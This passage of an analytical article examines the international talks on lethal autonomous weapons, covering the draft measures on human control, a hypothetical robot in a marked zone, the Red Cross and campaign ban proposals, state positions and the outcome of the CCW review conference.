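The Turkish delegate and In den Bosch afterwards spoke of "control and human judgment", which suggests that only the judgement has to be human. An army could then argue that a software boundary around the robot's area counts as control.

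The drafts listed measures to put the requirement into practice. Human Rights Watch does not name them among the final cuts, so they probably remained in some form.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Effect on a person's time to judge |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | Guarantees none, since the assessment can come before the mission |
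| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Keeps an early judgement from going out of date, if the limits are tight |
| No significant change to the mission without a human | Stops software from overturning an early judgement |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-deactivation or self-destruction | May let someone stop later shots, but perhaps not the first |

The limit on the number of engagements may be the most useful. If the limit is one, a person has to look again before the robot attacks anybody else. But the draft contains no figures, so a state could set the limit at fifty. The words "and/or" also let an army rely on a timer that switches the weapon off, without giving anyone a stop button.

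Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it does not require "constant direct human control" and that a robot may act by itself, including to protect itself, within limits a person has authorised. Arkin thought self-defence should never justify a robot killing a civilian. Under Türkiye's reading, an army could authorise self-protection in advance and leave the robot to decide when it was in danger.

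### A robot in a marked zone

Suppose a commander marks out a field 500 metres across, believes all the civilians have left, and orders a ground robot to shoot anyone who carries a rifle there in the next 12 hours. An operator can switch the robot off.

The definition covers this robot, because "anyone carrying a rifle" is a class and the software picks the people within it. If the robot could attack only groups that an operator had marked, it would seem to fall under the exception, and the safeguards in the text would not apply.

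The prohibitions do not automatically rule out the robot in the field. The army would have to show that it could anticipate whom the robot would shoot. If the software often failed to recognise a surrender in tests, the robot would arguably be illegal already, so the argument would depend on evidence that only the army has.

The commander has limited the target, the place and the time, as the draft requires, though the draft sets no maximum duration. Under the assumptions of the earlier border-strip model, there is about a 7 per cent chance that at least one civilian wanders into the field during the 12 hours. The operator's switch does little to protect the first person the robot shoots, because a bullet crosses the field in about a second.

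The army could therefore meet every measure in the table without anyone judging a single person before the robot fired.

### The ban that the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a ban that would cover this robot. It would apply to autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or have a target profile that represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty that bans them.

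The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would not put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The ban would still allow a robot that shoots only people whom an operator has selected. Requiring an operator to select the targets protects the human decision better than a veto does. But an operator with one second to approve each shot could meet this requirement, so even the strictest proposal in Geneva needs a separate rule on how long the operator has to decide.

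For targets other than people, the Red Cross would restrict autonomous weapons to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Other objects can stop serving a military use before the weapon strikes, and the Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The December draft limited these weapons to "military objects" inside a defined perimeter, but that limit was gone by July.

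Under the Red Cross rule, a ground robot could fire by itself at an armoured carrier like the one near Kostyantynivka. The soldiers inside would have no more protection than before, and one who climbed out with his hands up would depend on the robot to stop firing. The rule also depends on correct identification, which failed in 2003 when the Patriot crew mistook the Tornado for a missile.

The campaign Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that target people. Its second proposed ban covers weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, whereas the Red Cross's covers unpredictable ones. A very predictable gun that nobody watched might therefore fall under the campaign's second ban but not the Red Cross's ban on unpredictable weapons.

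### Governments that think existing law is enough

The United States argues that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington prefers national guidelines to a treaty and sought flexibility in the September text, including on human judgement. The Pentagon's own rule is similarly flexible, since it calls for "appropriate" human judgement without defining the word.

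The United States is right that no new treaty is needed to make it illegal to shoot a surrendering soldier, but existing law does not specify how long anyone must look at a soldier before a weapon fires at him. In den Bosch told Reuters, in a March report carried by ThePrint, that other states see gaps in accountability because the law binds states and people rather than machines.

Russia set out its view later in September at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. This is close to Arkin's argument, though the delegate offered no evidence for it. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Such a rule would constrain states very little,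 since a state could decide that switching the robot on counts as human control.

Israel opposed a mandate for binding rules in November, according to Khaama Press, which drew on Reuters. Human Rights Watch had earlier listed Israel with India, Russia and the United States among the states that repeatedly blocked treaty negotiations.

Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Guardian. Ukraine relies heavily on military robots, but its support carries little risk as long as Russia can block the protocol.

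### "Negotiate" or "develop"

Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Support had grown quickly. In September Human Rights Watch counted 70 CCW members in favour of negotiations, a majority, and by November around 100 countries supported binding rules. But the CCW decides by consensus, so majority support was not enough to open negotiations.

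The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument by consensus, then recommend what legal form it should take. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Governments could therefore end the two years with guidelines, whereas negotiating a binding instrument would have committed them to aim for a treaty.

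The change of word is a loss for the treaty's supporters, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems, because Russia or the United States could have refused the final text even under a mandate to negotiate. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements, and the new mandate allows opponents two more years without having to concede anything. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News.

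The Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed to a resolution that the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, approved in October. According to the Red Cross, 163 states called for negotiations on "an instrument" through that resolution. That is far more than the 100 or so that backed binding rules in Geneva. But the General Assembly has more members than the CCW, and a state can vote for an instrument without wanting a treaty.

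### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could take the talks to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, or negotiate among themselves. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, a group of governments wrote the 1997 mine ban treaty outside it, and most countries later joined.

A similar treaty on autonomous weapons seems unlikely before 2028, because its supporters have just agreed to two more years of talks in the CCW. It becomes more plausible if those talks fail. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Russia and the United States would probably not join such a treaty, and most of the countries that did might have few such weapons to give up.

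Supporters hope that a ban would still make the weapons disreputable and harder to sell. The mine treaty did this to landmines for years, although the United States, Russia and Israel never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia. Bangladesh's delegate told the expert group that arms control is "a calculation of security" rather than goodwill, and a country facing Russian robots may decide that its security requires robots of its own.

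In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a SIPRI researcher argues that governments are considering political commitments and continued dialogue as well as a treaty. A shared promise to measure and publish how long operators need to make a judgement would be easier to agree on than a ban, but also easier to break.

### Checking compliance

The December draft would leave states to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. They could choose whether to exchange information on legal reviews. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the September text requires anyone to share source code or training data.

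Defining the weapon by its capability helps inspectors a little, because engineers can test whether a gun has an automatic mode, while it is very hard to prove that the gun was in that mode on a particular night. A state that wanted to be believed could build guns without an automatic mode.

Without records, it is harder to check whether a robot stayed within limits on time and area. An investigator would need to know when the robot started, where it went, what it detected and whether anyone approved the shot. "Traceability", one of the words the group cut in September, would have given outsiders a basis for demanding those records. Negotiators could restore the word at the 2027 talks and also call for a record of the time between each alert and each shot, which would show how long the operator had to decide.
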